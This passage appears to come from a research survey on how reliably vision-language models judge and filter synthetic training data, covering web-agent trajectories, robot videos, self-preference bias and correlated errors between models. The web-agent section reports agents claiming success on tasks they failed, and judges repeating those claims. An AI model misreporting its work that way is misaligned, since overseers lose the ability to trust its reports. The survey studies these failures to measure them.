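|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
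| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.33 | 83% | 7,300 | 1,000 | 13.7% |
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.1 | 83% | 5,900 | 300 | 5.1% |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 70% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |

The lenient and strict judges each get 1,700 pairs wrong. The lenient one accepts 1,000 wrong pairs and rejects 700 correct ones, while the strict one accepts 300 wrong pairs and rejects 1,400 correct ones. With 1,700 mistakes, the share of wrong pairs in the accepted data could range from zero, if every mistake were a rejection of a correct pair, to 19.5%, if every mistake were an acceptance of a wrong one. The judges' 83% accuracy is only 13 percentage points higher than that of a judge that approves everything.

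The range widens when more of the pairs are wrong. *Probe to Act* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for browser agents in which failures may well outnumber successes before filtering. Gemini-3-Flash invents tasks on test websites and attempts them, and the larger Gemini-3-Pro decides from the final state of the page whether each attempt succeeded. Only attempts it judges successful can be used for training. In later rounds, the model being trained makes the attempts, and a judge again selects the successes.

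The effect of the judge's mistakes depends on how often the agent's attempts fail. After its first round of training, the agent in *Probe to Act* succeeded on 29.9% of the tasks in VisualWebArena, a benchmark set on the same websites. If its practice tasks are about as hard, the failure rate $p$ is about 0.7, and a judge with 83% agreement could leave a residual error rate anywhere from 0 to 36%.

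Narrowing such a range requires separate figures for φ and ψ, and ψ is hard to measure because it depends only on the wrong pairs. Suppose people check 100 pairs and find 30 wrong ones, six of which the judge had accepted. The estimate of ψ is 0.2, but with only 30 cases the true value could be from about 0.10 to 0.37. If φ is 0.9, the residual error rate could be from 4% to 15%.

### Web agents: three in ten accepted trajectories are failures

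*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurement for computer-use data. It contains 1,302 trajectories from agents running on four models, across five benchmarks that range from shopping sites to office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and decided whether each agent had achieved its goal. Where two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

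Twelve model judges then graded the same trajectories. Lù and colleagues report *precision*, the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, and *recall*, which is φ. Precision equals one minus the residual error rate.

| Judge | Precision | Recall (φ) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 35.7% |
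| Llama-based, passes scores of 4 and 5 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 47.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 16.2% |

No model judge reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the trajectories each one passed had failed. The experts disagreed with each other too rarely to explain that error rate. The Llama-based judge, which an earlier project had used to select training data, reads a model-written summary of how the page changed and scores the trajectory from 1 to 5. Almost half of the trajectories it passed had failed. The benchmarks' own rules let fewer failures through but rejected 44% of the successes, often over trivial differences. For example, one rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the name in a full sentence.

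For one of the benchmarks, WebArena, the published success rates and precision are enough to calculate ψ as well. They imply that the GPT-4o judge accepted 106 of 119 successful trajectories and 45 of 191 failed ones, so φ is about 0.89 and ψ about 0.24. These values are close to the 0.9 and 0.2 in the worked example, but the residual error rate is 30% instead of 8.7%, mostly because the agents failed 62% of the time. If they had failed 30% of the time, the residual error rate with the same judge would have been about 10%.

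The judge's leniency also varied with the agent. It passed 52.6% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's WebArena trajectories, while the experts passed 33.3% of the same set. So at least 37% of the trajectories the judge accepted from that agent were failures, even if it accepted every success.

Many of the judge's mistakes came from believing what the agent wrote. One agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but recorded a success, which the judge repeated. A third agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal and only put it in the basket, but the judge described a completed purchase. OS-Genesis, whose judge receives only the last three screenshots, runs the same risk.

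One experiment suggests that the judge made little use of the final page. GPT-4o mini reached 64.5% precision with the final screenshot and 60.7% with only the agent's reasoning and actions. Adding the page's text structure to the screenshot lowered precision from 64.5% to 62.1%.

All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models are much better at operating websites, so the figures mainly show how error-prone the data were in pipelines of that period.

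### Robot video: good rankings, shifting scales

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested 29 model judges on 800 videos from ten video generators, showing grippers, robot hands and human hands at work. A graduate-level annotator rated each video from 1 to 5, a second one reviewed the rating and an expert settled the result. *Instruction alignment* measures whether the right hand or gripper does the right thing to the right object and finishes the job. *Physical adherence* measures whether the motion could happen in reality, whatever the instruction was.

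The main measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the judge's scores rise and fall in exact proportion to the human scores and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The exact-match rate is the share of videos to which the judge and the humans give the same score. Random guessing would reach 20%.

| Judge | Instruction: correlation | Instruction: exact match | Physics: correlation | Physics: exact match |
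|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.733 | 48.1% | 0.489 | 33.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.709 | 34.1% | 0.611 | 24.5% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0.655 | 34.0% | 0.505 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.461 | 34.7% | 0.379 | 22.3% |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.775 | 51.2% | 0.645 | 43.4% |

The last row is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Ma and colleagues trained on about 12,000 videos with human-checked scores. Even after four rounds of practice, pairs of human annotators gave the same score 52.9% of the time and were within one point of each other 92.1% of the time. An exact-match rate of 50% is therefore close to the best a judge could achieve on this scale.

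Gemini-3.7-Flash has the highest correlation with human scores for physics among the general-purpose models, but its exact-match rate is barely better than guessing because it is too strict. It gave 65.5% of the videos a lower physics score than the humans did, while Qwen3.5-9B gave 73.3% a higher one. A filter that keeps scores of 4 and above would therefore discard many good clips with Gemini as the judge (a low φ) and keep many bad ones with Qwen (a high ψ). As with OS-Genesis, the correlation doesn't reveal such a shift, so anyone who switches judges has to set the threshold again using pairs that people have checked.

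Some of the mistakes are of a kind that matters for instruction-action pairs. Qwen3-VL-32B labeled a placement successful in a video where the bottle lands beside the target pad. VideoScore2, a model built for grading video, marked a task as completed although the refrigerator door stays closed. GPT-5.5 failed to detect duplicated stickers and extra hands. More frames didn't help GPT-5.5, whose overall correlation was 0.620 at two frames per second, 0.618 at four and 0.620 at eight.

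Special training helped a small model overtake much larger ones, although its lead over Gemini-3.7-Flash on physics is small enough to be due to chance. It is less clear how well the skill transfers to other kinds of video. On Physion-Eval, a separate collection of mostly non-robot videos, Ma and colleagues report *Youden's J*, which is φ − ψ in the notation used here. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad items at the same rate. Training raised it from 0.056 to 0.093. If φ were 0.9, a J of 0.093 would put ψ at 0.81, and filtering would only reduce an error rate of 30% to 28%.

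### Judging how well a movement is done

Judges do worst when the question is whether someone performed a movement correctly. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, April 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on gym exercises, diving and figure skating. For the gym exercises, the models were asked, for example, whether the person kept their back straight.

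They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect executions, so that a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. For a yes-or-no question, φ − ψ is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. With unedited videos and a basic prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.7% on one set of exercise videos and 56.0% on another, which correspond to φ − ψ of about 0.03 and 0.12. No model scored above 57.3% on either set under these conditions. Cropping the frames to show only the person raised Gemini's score on the first set to 60.0%, a φ − ψ of only 0.20. Gemini did better relative to guessing on still images, scoring 60.3% on questions where guessing would score 43.1%.

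On two of the three exercise datasets, the models rated the exercise as correct much more often than it was. Their written reasoning suggests why. One model wrote that the trunk was "likely parallel" because the person was in a squat, inferring the posture from the name of the exercise. The same kind of guess can cause a lift to be labeled "place bottle in box". If the judge guesses as the generator does, ψ is high for the errors that the generator is most likely to make.

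The wording of the criteria also affected the models' judgments. Monte e Freitas and colleagues described each criterion either positively ("the trunk should be parallel to the calf") or as the corresponding error. Although the information was the same, on two datasets the models approved more executions with the positive version than with the negative one. On the third, where the task was to list errors, the effect was reversed. Rephrasing the judge's prompt can therefore change φ and ψ even if the model and the data stay the same.

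Posture is harder to judge than most robot labels because a bent back may differ from a straight one by a few degrees, while the last frame usually shows whether a bottle ended up in a box. These results are most relevant to labels that describe how an action was done, such as "gently" or "with a firm grip", and to physical plausibility.

Older video models could be too lenient to be useful as judges. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), five models graded answers to questions about videos on a scale from 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA's average score was close to 4 for nearly every model it graded and every type of question. With a threshold of 4, a judge like this would accept most wrong answers along with the right ones. GPT-4o was much stricter, and its scores were closest to the reference scores. The reference scores came from text-only language models that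 were given a correct answer and debated each response, so the study measures agreement with other models, not with people.

Reviews from other models help only if the final judge can tell when to ignore them. Liu and Zhang also tested GPT-4o as a final judge that saw reviews from several weaker models, and its agreement with the reference fell below what it achieved alone. Selecting only the more reliable reviewers for each type of question didn't bring agreement back up.

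### Scores that barely depend on the image

A simple way to find out whether a judge looks at the image is to take the image away. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, did this with 26 models and 1,804 examples, most of which consist of an image, a question and an answer. The judge scores the answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after a change to the input. If the first score is $y$ and the second is $\hat{y}$, the *bias-deviation* is the average of

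$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

over all examples with $y$ above 1. It measures how much of the possible drop actually happened. If a judge gives an answer 9 points, and 3 after a black rectangle replaces the image, the deviation is 6/8, or 0.75. High values are good here, because an answer about an image that isn't there deserves a low score.

| Change to the input | Average of all judges | Gemini-3-Pro | Claude-Opus-4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
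|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| No question | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Black image and no question | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated image | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three named models used extended reasoning. A deviation of 0.19 means that GPT-5.1 would, on average, lower a score of 9 only to about 7.5 when the image is blacked out. An unrelated image would lower it to 6.6. General ability doesn't explain the differences, since Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 were both leading models when they came out.

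Nearly every judge detected mismatched questions and answers, but on average the judges were much less sensitive to mismatched images. Comparing two texts is evidently easier for them than comparing a text with an image. Wrong labels on robot clips are mismatches between text and images, and they are subtler than the ones in this test, which used random unrelated images. A clip of a lift mislabeled as a placement still shows the right bottle, box and gripper.

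Because some answers can't be checked, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that were allowed to abstain. The judges abstained in 7% to 26% of cases, and their overall results on the remaining cases were slightly worse than before. Instructing the judges to inspect the question, image and answer in turn raised the overall reliability score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.660 to 0.726 and that of GPT-5 mini from 0.612 to 0.645. Both scores are still well below Gemini-3-Pro's 0.869, so the choice of model matters more than the prompt.

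The researchers also made changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as altering the image without changing its meaning or adding a redundant description to the question. Judges were fairly stable here, but not perfectly. For an answer with 8 points, the average shift after an image transformation would be about 1.2 points, which is enough to carry many pairs across a threshold. Some judges also changed their preference between two answers when the order was reversed, and they were even more easily swayed by a longer version of the same answer. A verbose instruction may thus pass more easily than a short one that is equally correct. (Judges also tended to favour their own answers.)

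### Comparing two candidates instead of scoring one

Asking for an absolute score is part of the trouble, because the judge has no fixed standard for what a 7 means and may apply a different one on the next run. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared absolute scoring with showing the judge two candidates and asking which is better. It used AI-made images and videos for which people had already chosen the better of two versions.

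With no change to the model, Qwen3-VL 8B's agreement with human choices rose from 58.3% to 83.7% on a benchmark of edited images. GPT-5, a much larger model, reached 75.5% on the same benchmark with absolute scores. The gain was smaller for video, where agreement rose from 57.0% to 61.5% on one benchmark and from 62.0% to 73.3% on another.

Comparisons were also more repeatable. The researchers ran the judge five times on identical inputs and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would. Using comparisons raised alpha from 0.58 to 0.71 on the benchmark of edited images. When the researchers used comparisons to rank seven image-editing models, the ranking correlated at 0.86 with that of LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of outputs. The correlation for absolute scores from GPT-4.1 was 0.36. This contrast is less solid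 than the accuracy figures because it is based on only seven models and on scores collected from several papers.

The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a win counts only if it picks the same candidate both times. A preference for the first position therefore produces a tie instead of a false win. In each comparison, the judge has to pick a winner. On cases where people saw a clear winner, it was 83.9% accurate under this rule. When it was allowed to declare ties, it did so in almost 40% of these cases, and its accuracy was 54.9%.

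A comparison shows which of two instructions fits a clip better, but not whether either is correct. If the clip shows a lift and the candidates are "place bottle in box" and "open the oven", the better one is still wrong. DIAL's top-k rule has the same weakness. Comparisons are most useful when one candidate is likely to be right, for example when the generator has proposed both "pick up bottle" and "place bottle in box". The filter still needs an absolute standard to reject clips for which every candidate is wrong.

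Comparing two examples also doesn't help when the judge fails to detect what distinguishes them. Monte e Freitas and colleagues also asked which of two people did an exercise better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.1% of the time with still images, but only 51.2% and 52.5% of the time with exercise videos, where guessing would give 50%. In the diving and skating videos, accuracy was high when one performance was far better than the other and fell as the two became closer in quality.

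### A judge that is 62 times faster

Running a large VLM on every pair takes a lot of compute, so some pipelines instead use CLIP, the model behind DIAL, to measure how closely an image and a text match. Oshima, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *日本語 VLM構築に向けた合成データのフィルタリングの検討* (a study of filtering synthetic data for Japanese VLMs). A small VLM wrote questions and answers about 126 photographs taken in Japan. About 2,450 remained after the researchers removed malformed ones, and GPT-4o judged 62% of these wrong or unsuitable. GPT-4o's labels served as the reference, and they matched one researcher's labels in about 90 of 100 cases.

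The best of nine VLM judges was InternVL2.5-8B. The paper gives precision and recall, from which ψ follows:

| Filter | φ | ψ | Residual error | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 62% | 0 |
| CLIP | 0.83 | 0.56 | 52% | 0.06 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.94 | 0.43 | 43% | 3.82 |

CLIP was 62 times faster but removed less than half of the bad pairs. It gave one of its highest scores to an answer that described a train, a railway, Mount Fuji and a meaningless "rainbow-coloured stone iron". Most of the words matched the photograph, and the meaningless phrase barely lowered CLIP's single score for the whole text. This is a serious limitation for action labels, where one wrong verb can appear among correct nouns.

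Oshima and colleagues summarise each filter's performance by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.711 and CLIP scored 0.606. F1 can be misleadingly high for a lenient judge, because accepting every pair in this data would score 0.55. One VLM judge, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, accepted nearly every pair, with a recall of 98.5% and an F1 of 0.554. Another VLM rejected every pair and scored 0.

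CLIP was more useful as a first pass. Pairs with very low similarity were nearly all bad, so the researchers simulated a filter that discards them and sends only the rest to the VLM. It removed 660 pairs, or 27%, before the slow step and cut the total time from about 2.6 hours to 1.9, with no loss in F1. A stricter threshold would have saved more time, but F1 dropped sharply because CLIP began to discard good pairs. CLIP removes only the obvious errors, so those that get past InternVL2.5-8B mostly remain. The researchers examined some of these and found invented details, such as digital signs that weren't in the photograph, and an answer that put the Tokyo Skytree in Tsukiji, a district on the other side of the city centre.

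## Self-preference and shared errors when a model grades its own labels

The probability ψ that a judge passes a wrong label depends on the kinds of mistakes in the labels. A judge that reliably detects when a label names the wrong object may still pass a label that describes picking up an object as putting it down. When one model both writes and grades the labels, many of its mistakes may be of kinds it fails to detect.

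### Three reasons for a high score

Suppose model A writes an instruction for the clip of a gripper lifting a bottle, and model B writes another. A then grades both from 1 to 5 and gives its own instruction a 5. This high score can have three causes:

| Cause | A's instruction | B's instruction | A's scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's instruction is better | "Pick up bottle" | "Place bottle in box" | 5 and 2 |
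| Self-preference | "Pick up bottle" | "Lift the bottle" | 5 and 3 |
| Shared error | "Place bottle in box" | "Put the bottle into the box" | 5 and 5 |

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. A *shared error* is a mistake that generator and judge both make on the same example, so that the judge approves it. In the last row, A mistakes the lift for a placement both when it writes and when it grades. A also gives B's equally wrong instruction a 5, so this isn't favouritism.

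A person who watches the clip can tell whether A's instruction is correct. If it is wrong, they can reword it without changing its meaning and have A score it again, which separates self-preference from a shared error. If the score drops, A was favouring its own wording. If the reworded "place bottle in box" still gets a 5, A has misread the clip.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the score that judge $A$ gives to a response $r$ as

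$$S_A(r) \approx Q(r) + b_A(r)$$

where $Q$ is the response's true quality and $b_A$ is the judge's bias. Self-preference means that $b_A$ is higher for A's own responses. With a shared error, $b_A$ is high for every response that repeats the misreading, whoever wrote it.

Hard examples can make a judge look more self-preferring than it is. If A can't tell a lift from a placement, it will sometimes choose its own wrong label over a correct one because it is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour an inferior output over a better one when the inferior output is its own than when a similarly inferior one comes from another model. Suppose A prefers its own wrong label to a correct one in 30% of cases, and a comparable model's wrong label to a correct one in 27%. Its self-preference is then 3 percentage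 points.

The correction can be large. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that roughly 90% of measured self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty. But attributing the preference to uncertainty doesn't remove wrong labels from the training data. In the example, A still prefers its own wrong label 30% of the time.

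### Twelve models grade one another's captions

MM-JudgeBias noted that multimodal judges tend to favour their own answers. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, measured this tendency in detail with their Philautia-Eval method. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for the same 4,500 photographs, producing 54,000 captions. Every model then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores.

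The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them into a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per caption writer and one column per judge. These averages aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.819 and Molmo only 0.490, and some models also write better captions than others. Philautia-Eval corrects for this in two steps:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - m_j}{s_j} \qquad\qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - m'_i}{s'_i}$$

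The first step subtracts the mean $m_j$ from each judge's column and divides by the standard deviation $s_j$, which puts lenient and strict judges on the same scale. The second step does the same to each writer's row, which removes the judges' average opinion of that writer. A model's *philautia score* is the entry for its own captions. A score of 1 means that the model rated its captions one standard deviation above the judges' average for those captions.

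All twelve philautia scores were positive, both with and without reference captions. If positive and negative scores were equally likely and independent, this would happen by chance only once in 4,096 times. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | With reference captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
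| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

Labelling pipelines for robot clips usually have no human-written reference, so the right-hand column matches them more closely. Adding references lowered the score for some models and raised it for others, so it isn't a reliable fix.

In one example, Gemini's caption described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Gemini gave this caption the full 100 points, although the scores it gave averaged 76. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their usual level.

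Some related models favoured each other too. Four of the twelve use a Qwen language model as their core: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Nine of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT, reuses a trained component of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, and Koyama and colleagues could not determine why, because the developers don't disclose enough about the models.

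### What the standardisation removes

If a model's captions improve and every judge raises the model's standardised score by the same amount, the row's mean rises by that amount too and the philautia score doesn't change. The method therefore removes quality differences that affect every judge's scores equally.

It also removes information about how large the bias is. Suppose that, after the first step, eleven judges give a writer exactly 1.00 and the writer gives itself 1.01. Its philautia score is then $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.32, the highest value possible with twelve judges. If it gives itself 2.00 instead, the score is still 3.32. InternVL's 3.02 thus shows that it rated its own captions far above the other judges' ratings, relative to how much those differed, but not that it added many points.

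One unusual judge can also change another model's result. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low (−3.25) that it stretched the scale for the whole row. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score rose from 0.49 to 0.93, so its apparent fairness was partly an artefact of LLaVA-1.5's low rating.

The philautia score doesn't remove differences in quality that only one model recognises. Suppose a model reads small print better than the other eleven, and its captions correctly mention what a sign says. It will rate these captions highly, while judges that can't read the sign may treat the detail as invented. The model then gets a positive score even though its ratings are right. A misreading can have the same effect. Gemini may have given its beehive caption full marks because it favoured the wording, or because it misread the image as beehives both when it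 wrote the caption and when it graded it. The score can't separate these explanations, so the twelve positive scores are strong evidence that models rate their own captions more generously than other models do, but weaker evidence of self-preference in the strict sense.

Captions also differ from action labels. The judges had to consider whether a caption selected the important content of a photograph, which is partly a matter of taste. Taste matters less for a short label such as "pick up bottle", so self-preference could be weaker. But shared errors could be more common in labels for robot clips, because the clips involve motion, which VLMs often get wrong, and photographs don't.

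### Averaging several judges

Koyama and colleagues also built an ensemble, Pomms, that combines the scores of several judges. A selection procedure adds judges one at a time, and a simple statistical model weights them to match people's ratings of 26,382 captions.

An ensemble dilutes self-preference because each judge favours a different model's captions. If one of five equally weighted judges gives its own caption 20 points too many, the average rises by only 4 points. InternVL's captions got a standardised score of 0.34 from a five-judge ensemble, compared with 3.03 from InternVL alone. GPT-4o's captions got 0.23 from the ensemble and 1.08 from GPT-4o alone. But the ensemble underrated LLaVA-OneVision's captions, which got −0.90.

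On one benchmark, the five-model ensemble agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did, with rank correlations of 0.564 and 0.561. On another, the ensemble's correlation was lower than GPT-4o's, at 0.590 compared with 0.615, although a three-judge version reached 0.627. Running five models on every pair also takes far more compute than running one.

Averaging several judges doesn't remove an error they all make, such as mistaking the lift for a placement. The same is true of averaging repeated runs of one judge.

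### Comparing self-scores with gold judgments

Chen and colleagues take a different approach to separating bias from quality. They compare a model's verdicts on its own responses with *gold judgments*, which stand in for the truth. Their *DBG score* (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

$$\text{DBG}_A = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between A's response and another model's response to the same prompt $x$, $b_A$ is A's bias towards its own response, and $\sigma$ converts a difference into a probability of preferring A's response. In practice, the score is the share of comparisons in which A picks its own response, minus the share in which the gold judges pick it.

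For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers when judging them against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the gold judges chose them 54.5% of the time, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's would make Qwen look biased toward itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

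Small models had much higher DBG scores. In tests against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 points and one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Poor judgment may account for much of this difference. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time but it picks at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42 points, even though it has no preference for itself.

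The gold judgments came from three other language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. This limits how well the DBG score detects shared errors. If the gold judges also mistake a lift for a placement, A's approval of its wrong label matches the gold judgment and adds nothing to the score.

Part of the bias seems to depend on wording. When another model rewrote all the responses in the same style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A model may favor its own wording because it is more familiar. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each point in a text. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, median perplexity was 1.32 on its own responses, 2.60 on other models' responses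 and 7.04 on human ones.

A fixed format for robot labels, such as verb, object and destination, would remove many differences in style, but "place bottle in box" would still be the wrong label for the lift.

### Fine-tuning a judge on human writing

Schaffelder and Gatt also tested whether further training makes a judge less biased. They trained two Llama models on answers to the same questions, written by people, by one model or by several models. Each trained model compared pairs of summaries of 100 news articles. They measured bias as the judge's average preference for Llama's summaries minus its average preference for the others, on a scale where 0 means no preference.

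| Source of the training answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One model | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Several models | 0.159 | 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

The result for human writing has several possible explanations. After this training, the 8B judge chose the summaries from each source about half the time, as it would by choosing at random, so it may have lost some of its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones along with its bias. The original Llama models wrote the summaries, so the retrained judges were no longer grading output from exactly the same model. Unlike the DBG score, the measure also doesn't correct for quality.

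After training on human writing, the 70B judge still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones, though the gap fell from 0.620 to 0.498. A judge like this may reject good human labels in a mixed dataset even if it no longer favours its own.

Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same conversations also reduced their self-preference, to 2.1 and 1.1 points. If two models become more alike, each should favor its own answers less, but they may also make more of the same mistakes, which would make the reduction less useful.

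### From shared weights to shared training data

*BLIP* (2022), an early image-captioning system, provides a direct test of what happens when a captioner and the filter that judges its captions share weights. The captioner writes captions for web images, and the filter removes those that don't match. Both start as copies of one pretrained model. In the standard version, the developers then tuned the two separately on photographs with human-written captions. For comparison, they built a version in which the captioner and filter share most of their parameters.

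The separate filter rejected 25% of the captions, while the shared one rejected only 8%. Models trained on the data kept by the shared filter did slightly worse. For example, they retrieved the right caption for an image 79.8% of the time instead of 80.6%, and scored 103.5 instead of 105.1 on captioning unfamiliar objects. The developers attribute the worse results mainly to *confirmation bias*: the shared filter was less likely to reject the captioner's mistakes.

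No one checked how many of the rejected captions were wrong, so the rejection rates don't reveal ψ. The lower results with the shared filter suggest that it let through more harmful captions, but the differences are small. Even the separate filter may have missed many mistakes, because it started from the same weights as the captioner.

Generator and judge can also depend on each other in less obvious ways:

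| Relationship | Example | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | GPT-4o writes and grades in OS-Genesis | Everything except the prompt and the input |
| Same family | Gemini-3-Flash acts and Gemini-3-Pro judges in *Probe to Act* | Developer, and probably much of the training data |
| One learned from the other | LLaVA-OneVision trained on descriptions by LLaVA-NeXT | Mistakes in those descriptions |
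| Overlapping training data | Models from different developers | Public text and images, and similar training methods |

The same relationships matter when testing the downstream model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can inflate a model's scores because the judge is related to the generator of that model's training data.

A judge from a different developer can still share many of the labeling model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and having the same architecture added 7.6, so most of the excess over chance can't be due to a shared developer or architecture. More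 accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own developer.

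The pattern persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean they always fail on the same examples.

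Across a wider set of leading models, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but small models make many more errors. A mixed panel of eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while GPT, Claude and Grok together reached 93.3%.

Choosing a judge that writes differently is also an unreliable way to get an independent one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer. This excess was almost the same for pairs whose ordinary responses were closest in meaning (0.141) and pairs whose responses were furthest apart (0.139).

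A measure based on file compression worked better. If two models' responses contain similar sequences, a compression program can store them together in less space. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the excess fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict.

All three of these studies used text. With video, judges can also make the same errors because they receive the same frames. Wu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models*, had Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and GPT-5.5 score generated robot videos using the same 16 frames and the same guidelines. On 80 pairs of videos, each judge's preference matched the human majority 66% to 73% of the time. Wu and colleagues warn that the shared frames and guidelines may make the judges' errors correlated,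 though they didn't measure by how much. The sampled frames didn't always include the video's last frame, so if a gripper dropped a bottle after the last sampled frame, none of the judges could detect it.

### What shared errors do to the filtered data

The earlier example had 10,000 pairs, of which 3,000 were wrong. The judge kept 90% of the correct pairs and 20% of the wrong ones, so 8.7% of the kept pairs were wrong. Now suppose that a model closely related to the judge wrote the labels, and that 2,000 of the 3,000 wrong ones come from misreadings that the judge also makes. The judge keeps 90% of these, the same rate as for correct labels, but only 10% of the other wrong ones.

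| | Generated | Acceptance rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 7,000 | 0.9 | 6,300 |
| Shared misreadings | 2,000 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| Other wrong pairs | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 8,200 |

The judge now accepts 1,900 of the 3,000 wrong pairs. If $s$ is the share of wrong pairs that are shared misreadings, then

$$\psi = s\,\psi_{\text{shared}} + (1-s)\,\psi_{\text{other}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0.1 \approx 0.63$$

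The residual error rate is 1,900 out of 8,200, or 23.2%, nearly three times as high as before. The judge is better than before at catching other mistakes, but even if it rejected all of them, 22.2% of the kept pairs would be wrong. Shared misreadings make up 95% of the wrong pairs after filtering, compared with 67% before. The next generator or judge trained on this data may learn the same misreadings again.

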